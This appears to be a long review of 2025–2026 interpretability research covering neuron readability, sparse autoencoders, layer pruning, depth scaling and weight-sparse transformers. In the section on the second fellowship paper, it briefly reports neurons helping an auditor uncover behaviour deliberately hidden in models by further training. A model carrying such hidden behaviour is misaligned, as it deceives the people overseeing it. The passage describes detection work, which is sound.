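In a network that draws a picture, researchers can map a neuron's response to every input. They can't do this for every photograph or text, so they usually collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and try to identify what those inputs have in common. For years, most researchers thought this method was hopeless for a large share of neurons, but in 2026 several groups argued that it works much better than expected.

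### From neurons to directions

The best-known unreadable neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds strongly both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and co-authors discussed it in their 2020 essay *Zoom In*. They also described a car feature whose signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, into neurons that detect dogs. They suggested that the network was storing the car feature in dog neurons so that it needed fewer neurons overall, and called this superposition. Later experiments with the toy models described above showed that small networks can learn to do this.

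Neurons in language models looked no easier to read. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, OpenAI researchers used an automated method to explain neurons and succeeded with about 1.7% of them by their most generous measure. Many researchers concluded that they first had to separate the packed features, and the most popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder.

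A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c), x′ = W₂f + b

The list f has many more entries than x, and its entries are called latents. Training makes the reconstruction x′ as close to x as possible while holding most latents at zero, either by adding a penalty or by keeping only the k largest. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, so the autoencoder describes every activation vector as a sum of a few directions.

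The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how this can work. If one feature has the value 0.8 and the others are zero, the readings along the five directions are 0.8, 0.25, 0.25, −0.65 and −0.65. An autoencoder that has learned the directions and keeps only the largest reading reconstructs the activation exactly. Finding the directions is the hard part, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the features themselves.

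In real models the reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it misses has no interpretation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists splitting, where several latents share one concept, and absorption, where a specific latent takes over some cases that a more general one should cover.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

If autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on the resulting networks, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each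 autoencoder. They scored the descriptions mainly with the marked-words test in which Chen later found a shortcut.

The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks did noticeably worse in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

In a random network, each token still has its own fixed vector, and the random layers may largely preserve the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can then find a latent that is active on the word "river", and "the word river" describes it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, but the usual scores don't measure abstractness.

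In a related test, Korznikov and co-authors (2026) left the network unchanged and trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Both results are compatible with autoencoders finding something in trained models, but a high average score can't show that they have found the units the network uses. High scores for descriptions of neurons have the same limitation, and they are informative only if the method scores worse on random directions in the same layer.

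### A second look at InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation he had helped make famous. He argues that the late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because its architecture trained deep layers poorly and researchers had weak tools for examining them.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the two examples. The older tool starts from an arbitrary image and follows the gradient to one that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contain far more dogs and cats than cars, these synthetic images often picked up fur and whiskers that had little to do with the neuron's function. The team adjusted the method to follow the activations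 produced by real images, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

The cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat activate it too, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The "dog" neurons in the other example detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front activates them, and they pass the signal to later neurons for both cars and dogs. If a car feature were stored across these neurons, some later neuron would have to read out that particular combination, and Cammarata found none that did.

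He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that are now standard, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons, he now judges 99–100% easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small networks, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while in large ones separate neurons cover particular kinds. The theory of superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things, but he found that it combined related ones.

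In the most extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one combined the roles of ten earlier curve detectors by responding to curves and rings in general.

The V-shape explanation is convincing because it correctly predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars. The ten-neuron test is weaker evidence against superposition. Curves are common in photographs, and the toy models pack features together only when the features are rare, so the theory doesn't clearly predict packing in that layer. Another image classifier, AlexNet, also provides evidence for the older view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that AlexNet's neurons are less complete and less interpretable units of explanation than principal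 components. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, though, so neurons may be better units of explanation in newer architectures.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things. He attributes this to "recursive generalization", his term for a neuron growing like a tree during training, with each new response branching off an existing one. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

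One can connect almost any two things by a chain of plausible steps, so a chain proposed afterwards is poor evidence for this idea. But one can follow a neuron through training and check whether the steps appear in the predicted order. Cammarata reports doing this, including for the least readable neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1. He says these neurons spread to neighbouring features rather than arbitrary ones.

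For language models, he gives a preliminary estimate based on the openly available model Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% were not yet understood.

These percentages depend on judgements about how strong an activation must be to count, and whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated functions, but many of these turned out to be predicting that the next word is "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise. The estimate is also hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models,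 the tools and the standard for success have all changed.

### Measurements in a language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published more systematic measurements in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. A neuron in such a model computes

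h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the layer's input, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, and the second can have either sign, which is why neurons have two poles. The neuron then adds h times a fixed vector w to the residual stream.

They first asked how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%, which is small but not negligible.

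Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The analysis includes random directions as a baseline, the kind of control needed given the results on untrained networks. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

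Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model with the description could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- In the range of strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
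- A model could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so the overly broad description "places in the American West" might score almost as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a better contrast. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. A simulation must predict the activation token by token, and a writer who has misunderstood the neuron is unlikely to produce text that activates it beyond its natural maximum.

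All of this works best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. According to Tigges and colleagues, these activations have most of the effect on later layers, so the descriptions cover the most important part of what a neuron does, but not all of it.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

The figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. In a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means that every token passes through all the neurons. Within each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number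 it needs still rises about twentyfold:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The low percentage in Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

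The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons will be active only on those kinds. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai used a standard clustering method instead of the router to group the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

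The results undermine the idea that networks become simpler to explain as they grow, if explaining means accounting for everything that affects a prediction. Individual neurons could still be readable, because even if a model used 286,000 neurons for one token, each could have a clear function. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### What a neuron adds to the output

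Researchers usually describe a neuron by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, which connects the otherwise unrelated topics. An automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

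A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so it can't add "cat" in one text and "car" in another unless the multiple changes sign. It could still be polysemantic if w combined two unrelated concepts, but it would then add both at once. Shone and Dunlap found such combinations in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also tested two other objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, contrary to the objection that directions change meaning from layer to layer. The other objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, is true in that one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so one can still read how the model recalls it.

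Readable neurons can coexist with superposition elsewhere in the model. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all, and they write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Most of their output vectors must therefore overlap with others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression is most needed in the residual stream, and that superposition among the neurons as well would cause too much interference. This view would reconcile much of the evidence, but it is an expectation based partly on toy models.

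Theory also gives a reason to prefer neurons to arbitrary directions inside a layer. The layers of a deep linear network can be rotated freely, but a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes that freedom and makes the neurons' own axes special. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with autoencoders often overlooked this difference and used the layer's output, after the neurons' contributions are added together, instead of the neurons' activations.

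### Which texts the neurons are read on

A description that fits ordinary text may fail on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody foresaw, so its success on familiar documents is weak evidence of its value. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, companies' system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether we learn more from it about what the model will do than we would from reading the prompt.

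Goodfire's tests don't settle this. They go beyond the original documents by using newly written texts that activate a neuron more strongly than natural ones do. But the writer starts from the neuron's description, so the texts only test what the description already covers and can't reveal an unexpected second function.

The second paper from the fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found neurons useful for several practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without any labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find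 behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in models by further training and that was not obvious from the models' ordinary outputs.

### Who makes the case

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had talked with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata is one of the five people who wrote the technical paper, so the paper isn't an independent check of his essay. But he is arguing against his own best-known work, and he had no obvious reason to disown it.

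The strongest independent support comes from Arora and colleagues at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, who had their results before the essay appeared. The fellowship papers are also independent of Goodfire, and Anthropic had done much to popularise sparse autoencoders. The main critical measurements come from pseudonymous posts with no track record, but their methods are simple enough to repeat.

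*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that several well-known researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition network, found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Earlier that year, Goodfire's own *the world inside neural networks* had emphasised concepts that form curves and surfaces in activation space, such as the circle of months, which no single neuron could represent.

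### Describing, predicting and explaining

People disagree partly because they use "understand" to mean three different things. The easiest is describing a neuron in words that seem to fit its strongest activations, and Cammarata's percentages mostly reflect this kind of understanding. Predicting when the neuron will be active, and how strongly, is harder because the description can then turn out to be wrong. Tigges and colleagues show that such predictions often work for strong activations. Explaining a whole computation requires knowing how neurons and attention heads work together to produce an answer, which good descriptions of the parts don't necessarily provide. For example, a readable neuron may be one of several that redundantly compute the same thing, as in a fractured representation.

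For narrow tasks, neurons can take us some of the way to such an explanation. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons with which Llama 3.1-8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like does" or "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the scores of the two verbs. They then kept only the highest-ranked ones at their normal activations and fixed all the others at their averages. If d is the score difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

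(d with only the circuit − d with every neuron averaged) / (d in the full model − d with every neuron averaged)

About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, and setting only those 200 to their average activations removed almost all of the model's preference. Equally faithful circuits of autoencoder latents were no smaller. When a question required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer.

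Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands in the table above because, with the other neurons fixed at their averages, the circuit only has to preserve the model's choice between two verbs. Keeping the loss low requires preserving all its other predictions too. The attention layers also run as usual in this test, so the circuit doesn't explain how they bring the subject and the verb together.

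No one has explained a large language model's full computation in terms of neurons or any other units, and some researchers have stopped making this their main goal. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Another option is to build models that are easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, trains transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. Their circuits are simple enough to follow down to individual weights, but the method requires training a new model, so it can't explain one that people already use.

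## How efficiently language models use their layers

Deep networks can need far fewer neurons than shallow ones, as the sawtooth functions showed, but only if each layer builds on the results of earlier layers. Language models have dozens of layers, and researchers can often remove several with surprisingly little loss of performance. Either those layers do little useful work after training, or the usual tests don't measure what they do.

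### What a layer adds

Layer ℓ of a transformer reads a token's residual stream, the vector h, and adds an update to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(norm(h_(ℓ−1)))

The update comes from an attention step followed by a block of neurons, and "norm" rescales the vector to a standard length before the layer reads it. Because layers only add to a running sum, there are simple ways to test them:

- Skipping a layer leaves out its update, so the next layer receives h_(ℓ−1) instead of h_ℓ.
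- Swapping runs two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. If little changes, neither depends much on the other's result.
- The logit lens applies the output weights to h partway through the network, which gives the model's prediction if it stopped there.

### Removing layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected a transformer's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found much the same in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which typically kept 72–95% of their accuracy when one layer was deleted or two adjacent layers were swapped, with swaps doing less damage than deletions.

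In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, then briefly retrained the model. They could remove up to about half of Llama-2-70B's layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, suddenly fell to the level of guessing. Qwen models reached that point after about 20% of their layers were removed. But the loss on ordinary text rose steadily from the start, and removing any layers at all hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

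Later work confirms that multiple-choice tests overstate how well pruned models perform. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers from the original model. It recovered about 90% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required written answers. Even retraining all the weights of a pruned Llama on GSM8K's own training problems raised its accuracy on GSM8K only from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning.

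One reason is that errors accumulate. If the chance of getting a step right falls from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from 90% to 60%. Pruning also damaged individual steps. Removing a single middle layer of Llama made it much worse at giving the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Without layer 23, Qwen-2.5-7B often failed to close its brackets when writing code, although its text was otherwise fluent. Shrestha and colleagues had limited computing power, and they don't rule out that longer retraining could repair the damage.

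Expendable layers can also come earlier in the network. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) examines LLaDA, which produces text by repeatedly filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Its expendable layers are mostly in the first 40–60% of the network. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy when the skipped layers were suitably spread out, but only 40% when adjacent layers could be skipped.

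### More steps or smaller ones

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models combine more intermediate results or do the same work in smaller steps. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half of the network, except the last few, made much smaller updates relative to the residual stream than layers in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers did, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer.

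They then skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text, and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. These late layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction without producing results that the model reuses at later tokens. The logit lens supports this, because predictions begin to approach their final form at about the midpoint of the network.

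If a model solved hard problems by combining intermediate results across its layers, it should use its late layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average position of the influential layers for maths problems of increasing difficulty and for questions that require chaining several facts. The average did not increase in either case, though with only 20 examples per level they could have missed a small effect.

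They also fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so they concluded that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. The result suggests this, but the part of the larger model's activations that the maps fail to predict could still contain something new.

Several later studies report broadly similar results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that the share of effective layers stays about the same in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Neither harder tasks nor training on long chains of reasoning increases it. A model that writes out its reasoning can send each intermediate result through all its layers again, so fewer steps have to fit into one pass. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds weak late layers in protein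 language models too, most clearly in the ESM2 family.

Transformers can, however, learn to vary how many layers they use. The small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task. The models that did not have to preserve their general language ability adapted most clearly, reaching plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easier.

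### Equal steps towards the next token

A different measurement seems to give every layer an equal role. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used linear regression to predict the next token's number in the vocabulary from each layer's representation. If R_ℓ is the share of the variance that remains unexplained after layer ℓ, then

R_ℓ ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) × R₁

with nearly the same factor ρ at every layer. The law holds closely for many models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but not for T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so its twelve layers together reduce the unexplained share by only about 7%.

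This is compatible with layers being removable, because their contributions can be equal and all very small. If the other layers still made the same contributions, removing one would worsen the result on this measure by less than 1%. In larger models ρ is closer to 1, so each layer contributes even less.

But the measure is odd because it treats token numbers as quantities, when they are only labels. A model that assigns equal probability to tokens 1 and 9,999 isn't predicting token 5,000. He and Su also refit the regression at each layer, so it can use information that the model's output weights can't yet use. This may explain why they see steady progress in early layers, where Lad and colleagues' logit lens shows hardly any. The law also doesn't show that all layers are equally important, since it doesn't measure how much later layers depend on each one.

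### Why late layers have little effect

In most language models, a layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream but adds its update to the original. This arrangement, called pre-layer normalisation, makes training stable. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short calculation of why it also makes later updates change the stream's direction less. If L updates have length 1 and independent directions, their sum has a length of about √L, so the fifth update turns the stream by about 27 degrees and the 65th by only about 7. Later layers could compensate with larger updates, but weight decay discourages the large weights this would require.

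*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) blames this growth for its finding that nearly half the layers in popular models are less effective than expected. As the stream grows, a deep layer comes close to passing on its input unchanged. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested the effect of depth by training models that differed only in their number of layers. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best linear map raised the loss by more than 10%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is lower for better models:

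| Layers | Weights | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Going from 12 to 32 layers added only six effective layers and reduced perplexity by less than 2%. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's text gives the effective share at 12 layers as 75%, not 100%. Each layer below the threshold may also contribute a little.

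Muhtar and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, longer training texts and mixture-of-experts designs were each associated with slower growth of the residual stream and more effective layers. Weight decay may therefore do more good by slowing this growth than harm by keeping late updates small.

A more direct remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the input to layer ℓ by √ℓ. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that this scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers instead of making later ones more useful. Models that start shallow and gain layers during training make more use of their later layers, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports the same for models that run one block of layers repeatedly. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-normalised models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. Models using the paper's own method,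 which widens the residual stream, were still improving at 512.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that similarity between layers is weak evidence of waste. They convert the similarities between all pairs of layers into an effective number of distinct states, which is 1 if all L layers have the same representation and L if they have nothing in common. Each layer's representation is a running sum of updates, so any two layers share many terms. Even if every layer adds something entirely new, the effective number is therefore only 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models they measured, including five Qwen3.5 models, scored below 2L/(L + 1). They attribute these low scores mainly to similarities between updates, and warn that they don't show that layers are unused.

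### Two limits of infinite depth

Theorists study very deep networks by shrinking each layer's update as the number of layers L grows. They usually multiply it by either 1/L or 1/√L. With 100 layers and updates that originally have length 1, the total change is:

| Directions of the updates | Multiplied by 1/L | Multiplied by 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 0.1 | 1 |

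If each layer's update is scaled by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, only what the updates have in common remains as L goes to infinity. The representation then follows a smooth curve described by an ordinary differential equation, with the layer number acting as time. Updates in neighbouring layers should therefore be nearly parallel.

With the factor 1/√L, independent updates still add up to a noticeable change. The representation follows a stochastic differential equation, more like a diffusing particle, and neighbouring updates should be nearly at right angles. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, prove that the training of a simple residual network has such a limit at infinite depth, and that its features continue to change there. The random starting weights produce the diffusion, and training adds a smooth drift.

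The proof is difficult mainly because backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, uses the same weights as the forward calculation. This creates correlations that persist in wide networks, but their total effect disappears as depth grows. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because Yao and colleagues' network has one weight matrix per layer and no attention.

### Similar layers and the loss

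Real language models don't fit either limit neatly. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in models of different depths L. In the middle layers of Pythia models, the angle shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L, as expected for a smooth path. But updates from neighbouring layers point in very different directions, as in diffusion.

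They suggest that most layers make a similar correction, each with its own error, and that adding the updates together averages out the errors. For example, let each update be 1/L times the sum of a shared correction of length 1 and an independent error of length 3. Any two updates are then about 84 degrees apart, so they look almost unrelated. But over 100 layers, the shared parts add up to 1 and the errors to only about 0.3. In general, the square of the total error is about 9/L. Near the best solution, the loss grows in proportion to this square, so doubling the depth halves this part of the loss.

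Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of about 200 language models from the Chinchilla study with separate terms for width, depth and amount of data. The depth term fell with depth L as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3), which is consistent with averaging. They also trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When the 128-layer network's layers were unrelated, the decay exponent stayed near 1. When its layers were identical, which gives a smooth path, the exponent rose to 3 after enough training.

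With too little training, a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1, especially when the network had to learn very confident predictions. This could apply to language models too, so the exponent alone doesn't rule out a smooth path. The large angles between neighbouring updates are better evidence against it.

Averaging may occur within groups of layers, where each group performs a different function. When Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group seems to retrieve information about the tower, and a later group uses it to produce "Seattle". Such averaging would make the model harder to interpret, because removing one layer may have little effect even if its group is essential.

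### Whether the surplus helps training

The lottery ticket hypothesis, the best-known argument that surplus parts help a network learn, is about weights rather than layers. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019 that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task equally well by itself. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. In small image classifiers, networks with a fifth of the weights or fewer could match the full network. The same small networks did worse when they were trained from new random starting values.

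In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values generally failed, and researchers had to use values from slightly later in training. Finding the small network also requires training the large one first. The hypothesis therefore supports the view that surplus weights help the search, but it doesn't offer a way to avoid the computation they require.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models need all their layers. Muhtar and colleagues' 12-layer model never had the extra layers of their 32-layer model but came within 2% of its perplexity, so most of what the deeper model learned did not depend on those layers. However, the pruning results show that small differences in perplexity can accompany larger differences in ability. Results from models that gain layers during training suggest that the full depth isn't needed from the start.

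### Transformers with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) removes weights during training to make the remaining ones readable. The models learn to predict Python code. At the start of training, all weights can be nonzero. The number allowed to be nonzero then gradually falls, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. A zeroed weight can return if later updates make it large enough, so training can try many different connections.

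The OpenAI team tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections:

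1. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it determines the closing mark.

A circuit for nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the complete model did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so they may use a similar method.

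These models use few weights but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. For a model of fixed total size, fewer nonzero weights also mean a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both its performance and its circuits, probably because training can draw on more possible connections. The team has not yet scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and expects the method to remain too inefficient for the most capable models.

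They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

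*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable function, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one task may be incomplete.
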